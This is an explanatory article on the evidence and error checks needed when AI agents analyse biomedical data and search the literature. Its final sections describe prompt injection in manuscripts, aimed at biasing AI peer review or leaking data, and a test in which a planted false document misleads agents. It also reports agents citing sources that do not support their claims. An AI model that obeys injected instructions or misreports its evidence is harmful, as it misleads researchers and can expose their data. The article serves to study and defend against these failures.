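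An agent is more likely to write that earlier work "confirms" its finding than to give odds, so a reader has to look for overlap in the data. The main clues are the dataset's accession number (its identifier in a public archive), the hospitals, the recruitment dates and the number of patients. An abstract may give none of these, so the agent may need the full text.

Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that did look. When assessing whether a genetic variant was linked to the response to diabetes drugs, ClinGeX took into account that the supporting studies had overlapping groups of patients. It graded the evidence lower than two rival systems did, matching the experts' grade. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents notice such overlap.

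Restricting the agent to local files stops it from finding the paper, but the paper may have been in the model's training data. If so, the agent may rate gene A more highly from the start, and its analysis of the public dataset would then count the same patients a second time.

### Anchoring on what is already known

A paper about entirely different patients can still distort a conclusion if it affects how the agent interprets the data. This can happen through anchoring, for example, which is the tendency to stay close to a starting belief even when later evidence supports a different one.

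Zhang and Li tested agents that had no web or retrieval access on 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they prepared versions of the files in which the evidence for the correct answer was intact, missing or reversed. To reverse it, they might move a gene's activity to another type of cell, so that a different option became correct.

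The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original files and 83% with no files. When the evidence supported a different answer, they gave that answer in only 61% of runs and kept the original one in 30%. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they did not mention a conflict.

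The agents could analyse the data well enough. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the files and the questions. With the codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Accuracy without the files fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the original files hardly changed. The codes also removed other clues, so Zhang and Li consider it an important but unproven explanation that prior knowledge competes with the data.

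Removing the evidence also had less effect than it should have. In one run, an agent had to choose the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, after the researchers had deleted the answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In 35% of the runs with missing evidence, the Claude agents said that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. The multiple-choice format encouraged this, since an agent could rule out the other options.

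In this experiment, the files conflicted with what the model had learned in training. A retrieved abstract could have a stronger effect than that knowledge, because it states the expected result in the model's context. It could also make the disagreement easier to notice. The agents had no abstracts to read, so these results don't show which would happen.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models making a series of decisions as new data arrived changed their beliefs more than the data justified, especially at the first step. One possible reason Zhang and Li found the opposite error, too little change, is that they asked about well-known genes, on which a model may already have firm beliefs.

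Prior beliefs can also affect the computed claim itself, because real data often allow several defensible analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing beliefs analysed the same data in four fields, including biology, and often reached opposing conclusions. Those beliefs came from instructions, so it is an inference, though a plausible one, that reading ten abstracts about pathway B could similarly lead the tumour group's agent to choose the analysis that favours pathway B.

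### Studies that nobody published

Even an agent that weighs each paper correctly may get a false impression from the literature as a whole because of publication bias. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published than studies that found no effect.

Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a link between gene A and drug response if the link exists, and a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't. If only one laboratory studies the question and publishes whatever it finds, a positive paper multiplies the odds that the link is real by 80/5, or 16.

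Now suppose ten laboratories look for the link and publish only positive results. If there is no link, the chance that at least one of them finds one by accident is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If there is a link, at least one positive paper is almost certain. A positive paper therefore multiplies the odds of a link by only about 2.5. The agent can't tell from the paper which of the two situations it is in, and a more thorough search of PubMed won't find studies that nobody published.

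A model trained on published papers may have the same bias. That would fit GPT-6 Sol's overly positive predictions of study results.

Agents can add to the problem by quickly producing many analyses, from which a user can choose the most attractive. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail. The tumour group could do this by asking the agent to search for kinase inhibitors that work regardless of gene A, or to check whether the pattern in the counts disappears when one hospital's patients are left out.

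### Combined claims in Kosmos

Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, gives some idea of how often combined claims are right. The user supplies a dataset and an objective. Separate agents analyse the data and search the literature in parallel for up to 12 hours. Their findings go into a shared store, which the system uses to plan the next round of work. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

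In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it themselves. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
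| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a statement depends on two others. If each synthesis needed one correct analysis and one correct report from the literature, and Kosmos always combined them correctly, about 70% would be accurate (0.855 × 0.821). The measured 57.9% is lower, which suggests that Kosmos also makes errors when combining them. With only 19 statements, though, the true figure could be from about 36% to 77%.

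Mitchener and colleagues think the likely reason is that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as if they were scientifically valuable. The evaluators also noted that its claims tend to be too strong.

In one of its reported discoveries, Kosmos drew a correct conclusion along with an excessive one. It analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and found signs that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its literature search found that cells do this to save energy at low temperatures, which strengthened the hypothesis. The researchers who collected the data had reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it, so Kosmos couldn't have copied it from their paper.

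Kosmos also concluded that the cells were not making more nucleotides from scratch. The data could not establish this, because they contained only the amounts present at one moment, not the rates at which cells made or used nucleotides. A paper about recycling in other cold tissues would not have supplied those rates.

These figures compare kinds of statement from Kosmos alone, which always had access to the literature, so they do not show whether its conclusions would have been better or worse without that access. The influence of the literature is also hard to isolate because the papers Kosmos finds in one round help determine which analyses it runs in the next.

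### Analysing first and searching afterwards

A group can separate the two kinds of work by changing the order. The tumour group might proceed like this:

1. The agent analyses the files with folder-only access. The folder may include software manuals and papers about statistical methods, but no papers about gene A or pathway B.
2. The agent writes down its result and how confident it is. The group then freezes the result by saving a copy of the code, output and text where the agent can't change it.
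3. The group turns on literature access. The agent compares the frozen result with published work and records, for each paper, whether its patients overlap with those in the folder.
4. The agent writes its combined conclusion as a separate document. If a paper reveals a mistake in the analysis, the agent runs a second analysis, and the group reports both.

In the first step, the prompt should also allow the agent to answer that the data are insufficient. When Zhang and Li added this option to their questions, Claude agents gave the original answer less than half as often when the data no longer contained the evidence, and their accuracy on intact data did not change.

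This order keeps retrieved papers from influencing how the agent computes its claim. If the agent reads about gene A first and picks a cut-off that makes gene A stand out, the factor of 6 from the folder partly reflects the paper, even if the patients are different. Freezing the result lets the group see what the data supported on their own and what the literature added. It also keeps disagreements visible, because the agent can't quietly adjust the analysis until it agrees with the papers. The case for this procedure is inferred from the experiments on anchoring, none of which tested the procedure itself.

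The agent still has knowledge from its training in the first step. The group could replace gene names with codes, as Zhang and Li did, and restore them after the freeze. But until then, the agent couldn't use its knowledge of genes to notice that a sample labelled as male has no Y-chromosome gene activity, or to connect genes to pathways. Codes also don't guarantee that the agent won't recognise the study, since models still did so in one of the ten coded tasks.

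An agent that postpones the search may also miss a convention, such as reporting the effect of starting vision per five letters, or spend hours on a question that researchers have already answered. Methods papers in the folder can reduce the first risk, and a group member who knows the field can reduce the second.

The largest drawback of restricting an agent to local files may be lower statistical power. An agent that compares all 20,000 genes needs a very strict threshold to avoid false positives. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so a gene needs a p-value of 0.0000025 or less. If an earlier paper gives the group a reason to test gene A alone, the threshold stays at 0.05, and a real effect that would have been missed among 20,000 comparisons may become detectable.

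The group can keep this advantage by naming gene A and the exact test before the agent opens the files, and leaving the rest of the literature until after the freeze. This works only if the folder contains no patients from the earlier paper. If the group took the idea from the public dataset it added, it would have to exclude those patients and test gene A only in its own patients.

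## How a reader can check the conclusions

A colleague who took no part in the tumour group's analysis receives the agent's write-up and wants to know whether to believe it. Each kind of claim needs a different check:

| Claim | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Computed: 214 genes differ | Rerun the saved code on the saved files | Whether the analysis was the right one |
| Reported: gene A responds to this class of drug | Open the paper and find the passage | Whether the paper is right |
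| Combined: the drug acts through pathway B | Do both, then test the inference | Whether the mechanism is real, which may take an experiment |

An agent restricted to local files may have no document to cite for the sentence about gene A, and the colleague then has to search for one.

### Why a result that reruns can still be wrong

Rerunning the code shows whether the number in the write-up came from that code and those files. This exposes numbers the model made up or miscopied, but not mistakes in the code, which produce the same wrong number each time. In the eye study, the agent even repeated its mistake when it wrote new code.

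*OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors in an open-source agent that alternates between analysing data and searching PubMed. In one case study, the agent used data from 325 people in an Alzheimer's study to find the blood test that best predicted the results of brain scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in this disease. The researchers checked every script against the results reported from it and found complete agreement. The agent also chose the same blood test as people did in a separate analysis with different software.

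Roberts and colleagues ran this case ten times while refining their instructions, and they found serious errors that rerunning the script would not have revealed. The agent at first read empty cells as zeros, so it classed people with no scan result as having no amyloid. It also counted duplicate records as separate participants. It took its cut-off for a positive scan from the literature instead of using the one the study had set in advance, so knowledge of published work made a computed claim worse.

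To catch such errors, the colleague has to look at what the code did to the data. The colleague can compare the number of patients the tumour group recruited with the number of tumours left after each step, and check that missing values stayed missing. A stronger check is for a second analyst to repeat the analysis from the raw files without seeing the agent's code.

### Testing the inference

The claim about pathway B rests partly on gene A being on the list of 214. A short calculation shows how little that is worth. If pathway B contains 100 of the 20,000 measured genes, a random list of 214 genes would include about one of them:

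`214 × 100 / 20,000 = 1.07`

A random list has about a 66% chance of including at least one. Eight genes from pathway B would be more interesting, but they aren't eight independent pieces of evidence, because genes in the same pathway often rise and fall together.

The colleague can also shuffle the labels that say which patients responded and run the whole analysis again. Shuffling breaks any real link between the genes and the response but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. If the code still finds 150 genes on a typical shuffle, most of the original 214 are probably due to chance.

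Roberts and colleagues used this kind of control in a case study of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that develops in stages. OpenScientist proposed four hypotheses from one dataset and tested them on a second. The researchers also gave it a copy of the second dataset in which they had shuffled the disease stages, without telling it. The agent found support for three of the hypotheses in the original data, but reported no support for those three in the shuffled copy and noted that the signal there was unusually weak.

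In the control with shuffled data, the agent still found 582 gene differences, compared with 6,653 in the real data. A sound method should usually find few or none after shuffling. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that some hypotheses kept their statistical support in randomised data.

Roberts and colleagues' treatment of the fourth hypothesis is also doubtful. The agent rejected its own idea that the decisive change comes at a later stage of the disease, because it found more gene differences at the first stage. They count the same pattern in the shuffled data as a replication, but it should have made them less confident in the finding. A pattern that remains after shuffling is unlikely to be about the disease and could come from the sizes of the patient groups, for example.

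In another case study, the computed claims were better supported than the conclusion drawn from them. The agent compared brain cells with and without the protein tangles seen in Alzheimer's disease, and an expert who recalculated the differences in gene activity got nearly the same values (a correlation of 0.983). But the cells came from only eight donors, and the statistics did not account for the similarity between cells from the same person. The agent also based its proposed mechanism partly on a gene whose activity differed by about 1%, because the difference was statistically significant. Kosmos, whose combined claims were its least accurate, seems to have had the same weakness.

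*Nature Medicine* published a later version of this work in November 2026. Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that experts evaluated five case studies. One was a preplanned, blinded comparison in which OpenScientist's results agreed with an independent human analysis of protein data. This is better evidence than the Alzheimer's case, where the researchers could see the errors and adjust their instructions. The summary also describes the myeloma result more cautiously, as a weaker signal in the randomised data.

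None of the five case studies compares what researchers find with and without the system. Readers also can't estimate a typical error rate from them. Roberts and colleagues say in the preprint that they chose seven case studies from 29 topics, mainly because the users had stayed involved and completed an expert evaluation.

### Four questions about a citation

When the agent cites a paper for the sentence about gene A, the colleague can ask four questions:

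1. Does the paper exist?
2. Is it relevant to the claim?
3. Does it support the sentence?
4. Did the agent read it?

**Existence** is the easiest thing to check about a PubMed identification number (PMID), but it is a very weak test of whether the cited paper is relevant. *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* audited the PMIDs cited by two small Gemini models. Without access to PubMed, the models cited 335 PMIDs. Of these, 327 belonged to real papers, but only 3 of those papers were judged relevant to the claim. For one claim about molecules that regulate inflammation, a model cited a paper called "The proper eyeglasses for children". When the models could search PubMed, 67% of the papers they cited were relevant.

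PubMed assigns its ID numbers roughly in sequence, so a made-up number of the right length will often lead to a real paper.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found much the same with newer agents. Only about 35 of the 4,863 identifiers they cited were fabricated. Two of the models gave existing identifiers more than 99% of the time. The third, GLM-5.1, did so 84.7% of the time, and most of the identifiers it made up were clinical trial registration numbers. A made-up trial number is probably less likely to match a real one than other made-up identifiers are, since most of the possible numbers have never been issued.

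Checking **relevance** requires someone to look at the cited paper. *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* used a language model from a different company, Qwen3.8-27B, as the judge. The model received the claim and the cited paper's title and abstract, and had to answer "yes" only if the paper studied the specific things in the claim and the relationship between them.

The judge was tested on 50 control cases. In 25, SciFact's experts had linked the abstract to the claim, and the judge accepted 21. In the other 25, the abstract belonged to a different claim, and the judge accepted none. If the judge misses 16% of relevant papers in general, the true share for the searching agents would be about 80% (0.67/0.84).

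The controls leave out the harder cases, though. An agent that searches for gene A and kinase inhibitors will rarely return a paper on an unrelated topic such as eyeglasses. It is more likely to mistakenly return papers about gene A and some other kind of drug, and the judge may accept too many of those. The 67% could therefore be too low or too high, but neither error could plausibly close the gap with 3 in 327.

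A reader can expect some citations to be unhelpful, even when the agent could search the literature. When the searching agents cited anything in a verdict, they included at least one relevant paper 77% of the time with one model and 84% with the other. The judge accepted none of the references in the remaining verdicts.

A stricter test is **support**, meaning whether the cited source backs the claim. A paper may study both gene A and kinase inhibitors and report no connection between them. *SourceCheckup*, an automated method for checking medical references, tests for support by splitting a model's answer into statements and comparing them with the cited sources. Its preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that the method agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

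The published version by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their references. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

Those models are now several generations old, but the problem persists. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined commercial research agents and warns that a claim can be factually wrong even when its link works and the linked page is relevant. *OpenBioRQ* also checks separately whether sources support the claims, because checking only that the sources exist would wrongly suggest that the agents' citations were excellent. However, its judge, GLM-5.1, reads only the title and abstract, so it could reject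 a sentence supported by a table in the full text. GLM-5.1 is also one of the models whose citations the study audits.

An agent can also reach a correct conclusion but cite a source that doesn't support it. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), a Gemma model had to decide whether the literature supports the claim that reactive oxygen species, highly reactive molecules that cells produce, activate a protein called FoxO3a when neurons die. The model correctly answered that it does, but the sentence it cited was about how these molecules sense the size of microbes and gave no evidence about neurons. A benchmark that scores only the answer would give full marks, but a reader who opened the cited paper would still not know whether the claim is true.

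The colleague can't tell from the write-up whether the agent read the paper it cites. They need the search record to see whether any search returned that paper. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, the searching agents almost never cited a paper that no search had returned. One did so for none of the claims where it gave citations, and the other for 2.6% of them.

An agent that retrieved a paper may have read only its abstract. If the write-up describes a dose or a result from a table, the record should show that the agent fetched the full text. If an agent restricted to a local folder cites a paper that isn't in the folder, a reader should assume the reference is wrong until someone has opened the paper.

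### Why a search is hard to repeat

Even if the colleague sends the agent's exact query to PubMed again, the index and the translation rules may have changed since. If the colleague instead gives the agent the original question, the model may write a different query altogether. The only reliable way to see what the agent saw is to store it at the time:

- the query, both as the agent wrote it and as PubMed translated it
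- the date and the database
- the identification numbers that came back, in order, and the total number of matches
- the text that the model received

The text is useful even though the colleague can look up an abstract from its number, because a connector may shorten the abstract before passing it on. In the fixed-query condition of *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, the models received at most 1,500 characters of each abstract. The conclusion usually comes last, so shortening a long abstract could remove it.

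The experiment used the live PubMed index and stored every response from PubMed and every output from the models. Anyone can use these files to reproduce the published figures without querying PubMed. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) explains that some benchmarks go further and have all agents search the same frozen collection with the same search program. The tumour group can save the results of its own searches, though it can't freeze PubMed itself.

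With the stored results, the colleague can judge whether the agent's conclusion was reasonable given what it found. The colleague can then run a new search to see whether the conclusion still holds, and the date of the original search helps explain any difference. In one case study, OpenScientist missed a paper linking a blood protein to long life because PubMed had not yet indexed it, and a reader without the search date could easily blame the query.

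Roberts and colleagues list poor citation tracking among their system's faults. The system's literature summaries don't make clear which paper each statement came from, and it writes the final report from summaries instead of going back to the data. An error in a summary can therefore reach the conclusions and be hard to trace.

### Provenance records in Claude Science

A provenance record shows which code, data, queries and documents produced a result. Claude Science keeps one for each version of every file the agent saves to the project, such as a chart or a report. According to Anthropic, the record has five tabs, which hold the surrounding conversation, a script that should reproduce the file, a log of the commands that ran, the installed software with version numbers, and any findings from an automatic reviewer.

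The script may not match the log, and Anthropic tells users to trust the log when that happens. A colleague who downloads the script and gets 214 genes may therefore not have repeated the original analysis, and should compare the script with the log.

The log may also leave out attempts the agent abandoned. Anthropic's glossary defines the log as the part of the session's notebook that produced one version of a file. If the agent tried ten cut-offs and saved only the chart from the last one, the other nine might appear only in the full notebook. The colleague would need to see those nine to know whether the agent had picked the most attractive result.

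A few hours after a session ends, the application deletes any files the agent didn't save to the project, which could include papers the agent's code downloaded. Saved files and their records remain if the user deletes the session, but not if the user deletes the project. None of the five tabs is specifically for literature searches, so the tumour group should ask the agent to save its queries and results as a file.

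Even a complete log can be hard to use. It might show that the agent retrieved 12 abstracts before writing that gene A responds to this class of drug, but not which abstract contains the evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every important claim should link to the specific passage or result behind it, and that the record should keep contradictory evidence visible. W3C PROV, a web standard, can describe which people, programs and files produced a result, but not whether a passage supports or contradicts a sentence.

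Early users liked the records but still found mistakes. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute who uses Claude Science to write literature reviews, told Mackenzie in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that it gives much more information about where each fact came from. But it made occasional errors, so his team had to check the reviews carefully. It also could not open paywalled papers, and Lecoq thought it needed to get better at judging a study's quality instead of counting how many papers agree.

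### What a reviewer agent can catch

The automatic reviewer in Claude Science is a separate agent that rereads the main agent's recent answers and compares them with the record of what ran. According to Anthropic's *The reviewer*, it looks for problems such as a result reported as computed when no code ran, a number that contradicts the file it came from, or a citation that doesn't support its sentence. It runs after responses and periodically during long tasks. It is on by default in the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, but Pro users have to turn it on for each session.

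Anthropic said at the product's launch that the reviewer "checks citations and calculations", but according to the documentation, it does not rerun analyses or judge whether the method was right for the research question. If the tumour group's agent wrote code that wrongly dropped five patients and then accurately reported the result, the reviewer could easily pass the write-up because it would match the record. The reviewer also checks whether the agent followed an approved plan, so it would have a better chance of catching the eye study's injection count, which the agent included even though the plan ruled it out.

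The main agent may respond to a reviewer's finding by fixing the work or by explaining why the finding doesn't apply, so the colleague should read the findings as well as the final text. Anthropic's *Claude Science* says that the reviewer "reduces, but doesn't eliminate, errors" and that users should verify results before relying on them.

Biomni, a competing biomedical agent, has a similar feature. Phylo's *Ask a second agent to critique a completed Biomni response* describes a separate agent that looks for scientific errors, misused data and missing limitations after the main agent has finished. This check is broader than comparing an answer with a record, but Phylo is Biomni's vendor, and its description gives no success rate.

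Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how many errors the Claude Science reviewer catches. Stephen Francis, a brain tumour researcher with early access, told Mackenzie that accuracy improved noticeably after Anthropic added a button that makes the system check its own output sceptically. That is encouraging, but it is one user's impression. Tests of other automatic checkers give some idea of how well the reviewer might work.

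*Beyond fabrication* (2026) comes closest to the reviewer's job. It examined whether the numbers in papers written by AI agents can be traced to the evidence behind them, and compared the answers with human judgements. In the final test, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 97% of the traceable numbers, but 11 of the 102 numbers it accepted were not traceable.

Finding errors in finished manuscripts seems to be much harder. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models found 12.1% of 145 known errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Under the ordinary instructions, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends, the kind of error that made better starting vision look harmful in the eye study. The models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, are well behind current ones, so the rates are probably out of date. Specific instructions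 may still help newer models, and Claude Science lets users add their own checks to every review.

A checker that catches most errors may still be tiresome to use if it also flags correct work. *AI CFD Scientist* (2026), which describes an agent for simulating fluid flow, reports a test of the agent's checker on results with 16 planted faults. The checker caught 14 of the faults, but it also flagged all four results without faults. The paper attributes these false alarms mostly to figures missing from the test files.

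False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose a write-up has 100 references and two are fabricated. A checker that catches both but also flags 10 of the 98 real ones will produce 12 warnings, only two of them correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that look for fabricated references, reports that if 2% of references are fabricated, one in six to ten warnings from the best programs is correct. For the programs that flag references most readily, fewer than one in 35 warnings is correct.

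Combining two different checks can reduce the work. *Beyond fabrication* also tested a conventional program that matches numbers by fixed rules. A number was traceable in 51 of 52 cases when both the program and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted it, and in 40 of 50 when only Claude did. A colleague with one afternoon to check the tumour group's write-up could start with the numbers that pass only one check and leave those that pass both until last.

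## What literature access lets in and what it lets out

A cited paper can exist, be relevant and support the sentence that cites it, but still mislead because it is wrong. With literature access, the tumour group's agent may read withdrawn papers, fake papers, and documents with hidden instructions for AI systems. Searching also sends information out of the laboratory. An outsider could work out from a few PubMed queries which enzyme the unpublished drug blocks.

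### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when its results turn out to be unreliable, whether through honest error or misconduct. The paper usually stays online, and its PubMed record keeps the words that made it match a search. PubMed labels the record with the publication type "Retracted Publication" and links it to the journal's notice. An agent can exclude these papers in the query:

`gene A AND kinase inhibitors NOT retracted publication[pt]`

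Without this condition, an agent that receives only titles and abstracts from the connector will miss the label unless the journal has also put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, as many do.

Models rarely recognise a retracted paper on their own. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention online. The models had no web access, but the retractions were old enough to have been in their training data. The best model recognised 29 (18%) and the worst 19 (12%). Their answers often stated that nothing in the text indicated a retraction, which suggests that the models had looked for a label instead of recalling the retraction.

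A retraction label does seem to help. Thelwall's comparison set of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" in their titles. When the three models read the full texts, they detected the retraction in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but passing on the label takes a connector almost no extra work.

Restricting the agent to local files doesn't keep out retracted results, because the model may have learned one in training, and a journal may retract a paper after the group has saved it. For *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

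Tools that can search do better, but not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine tools in summer 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 had the best result, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold as research tools, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

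The scoring was strict, since a tool got no credit for calling a retracted paper "controversial". Writing overviews is closer to what an agent does, and in their overviews the tools presented between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* suggests that some research tools did badly because they rely on their own databases, which they don't regularly synchronise with PubMed. Current versions may have improved.

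A low count of retracted papers can also mean that a tool didn't find them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* put 93 questions about retracted stem-cell papers to three chatbots. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the retracted papers rather than screened them out.

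Checking the database is better than asking a chatbot to screen a finished reference list for retractions. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, researchers who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications found that the chatbots were unreliable at identifying the retracted ones and gave different results for the same prompt. The tumour group's agent could instead write a short program that looks up the publication type of every PubMed number in the write-up. This would miss only retractions that have not yet reached PubMed.

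### Fabricated references and papers

Many fabricated references probably come from careless authors who ask a language model for supporting literature and paste in the results without opening them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a test of GPT-4o in which 35 of the 176 references in six generated reviews did not exist, and 64 of the remaining 141 contained errors.

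Some fabricated references end up in published papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of open-access papers in PubMed Central that flagged thousands of suspected fabrications. These typically had a plausible title and author names but the identifier of an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A broader audit, cited in *MuninAI* (2026), estimated that preprints and journal articles from 2025 contained about 146,000 fabricated references.

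That is a small share of all references. PubMed alone gains over 1.5 million records a year, which would contain about 45 million references at 30 per record. The danger is greater when an agent draws on a badly affected paper. Suppose the tumour group's agent finds an article that states that gene A predicts response and cites a trial that never took place. If the agent repeats the sentence and copies the reference, the write-up will appear to be supported by an earlier trial.

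Literature access also provides the remedy, because it lets the agent look up the identifier and compare the title with the one in the reference list, which a folder-only agent can't do.

Fabricating a whole paper takes more effort. According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, a group of scientists posted findings online in 2024 about bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to computer use. They had invented the disease, the authors and the funding. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, the researcher behind the project, explained it in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

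She left obvious clues that the paper was fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and he was listed at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. She wrote in the methods section that the paper and its 50 participants were made up, and in the acknowledgements she thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots still suggested the disease, though not at first when she described red eyelids. They eventually proposed it after she had ruled out conditions such as allergies and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A peer-reviewed article then cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, which she believes made the models more likely to treat it as real.

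The experiment shows that a fabricated preprint can get into a chatbot's answers, but it does not measure how often that happens. It also can't distinguish what the models learned in training from what they found by searching. Blocking searches would not keep out an invented finding that a model had already learned in training. An agent that searches bioRxiv as well as PubMed needs to treat a single preprint more cautiously than a finding that several groups have published.

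A false claim is also harder to spot when it reads like ordinary medical writing. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in *Lancet Digital Health* in which Omar and colleagues sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. Safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

### One false document among true ones

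*DRNOISE* (2026) tested whether an agent rejects a false document when it can also find the evidence against it. The test used 100 questions about invented business records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every shipment on time. The agent had to combine several records to answer each question, and two separate sets of records led to the same answer. In the second condition, the researchers changed only one thing, adding an ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer.

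| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

Most of the new errors repeated the answer in the false document. GPT-5.4 gave this planted answer to about 80% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It did better in a different research system, where the false document lowered accuracy by 48 points.

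The agents failed for two reasons, which a formula from *DRNOISE*, here with simpler symbols, keeps apart:

`P(false answer) = (1 − r)·a + r·b`

Here *r* is the chance that the agent finds evidence refuting the false claim before it stops searching. The agent gives the false answer with probability *a* if it doesn't find such evidence and with probability *b* if it does. Suppose *r* is 50%, *a* is 95% and *b* is 40%. The agent then gives the false answer 67.5% of the time. Even if a longer search always found the refutation, the agent would still give the false answer 40% of the time. The agents in the experiment ended their searches early, and they sometimes kept the false answer after retrieving decisive evidence against it. General instructions to verify claims reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

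These were business questions, but scientific evidence often has the same form. Three papers might show in their tables that gene A responds to kinase inhibitors, while the first line of one press release says it doesn't. The tumour group can ask the agent to list the measurements behind each claim and, where the counts in the folder are relevant, to check the claim against them.

### Hidden instructions

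Prompt injection is text in a retrieved document that the model treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved text together and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should follow. The injected text may be invisible to a person, such as white text on a white page, but a program that extracts text from a PDF still includes it.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) discusses manuscripts in which researchers hid instructions to get favourable reviews from AI systems. It cites tests in which hidden instructions worked 98.6% of the time and raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. It also warns that such instructions could bias literature summaries.

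Prompt injections do not always work. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), researchers added a hidden instruction of the kind found in real manuscripts to two rejected conference papers and had GPT-4o review them five times. The model mentioned weaknesses despite the instruction not to, and it gave high ratings with or without the hidden text. Whether an injection works evidently depends a lot on its wording and on the model, and a result from peer review may not carry over to an agent that reads papers during a data analysis.

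PubMed has no label for these documents. Software can find invisible passages by comparing what a page displays with the text it contains, but this method doesn't detect an instruction in plain view. Restricting the agent to PubMed abstracts probably lowers the risk, because abstracts are short, plain text and many people read them. Full texts, preprints and open web pages give an attacker more opportunity.

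An injected instruction might be only to praise a paper or leave out a rival's. The worst case for the tumour group is an instruction that gets the agent to leak the group's data, which it can do only if it has a way to send information out.

### What a search query gives away

Even with no attacker involved, a search discloses something. Suppose the group's drug blocks an enzyme called kinase K, and the group has told nobody. The agent sends these queries in one afternoon:

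| Query | What an observer could infer |
|---|---|
| `kinase K inhibitors` | The laboratory is interested in drugs that block kinase K |
| `kinase K inhibitors AND liver toxicity` | It may have such a drug and be worried about side effects |
| `gene A AND kinase K` | It has a reason to connect the two |
| `gene A AND treatment response AND biopsy` | It probably has tumour samples from treated patients |

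None of the queries contains a number from the folder, but the first may be enough to reveal the project if few researchers consider kinase K a drug target. The others also indicate that the drug has probably reached patients, that it may harm the liver and that gene A might predict who benefits.

Encryption hides the text of a query from others on the network, but the service that answers the query has to read it. With the PubMed connector, both Anthropic's and NCBI's servers read it. The request also carries a network address, and possibly a key, that can identify the laboratory. A group might reasonably be willing to let a national library know about its interest in kinase K, but not a commercial web search provider.

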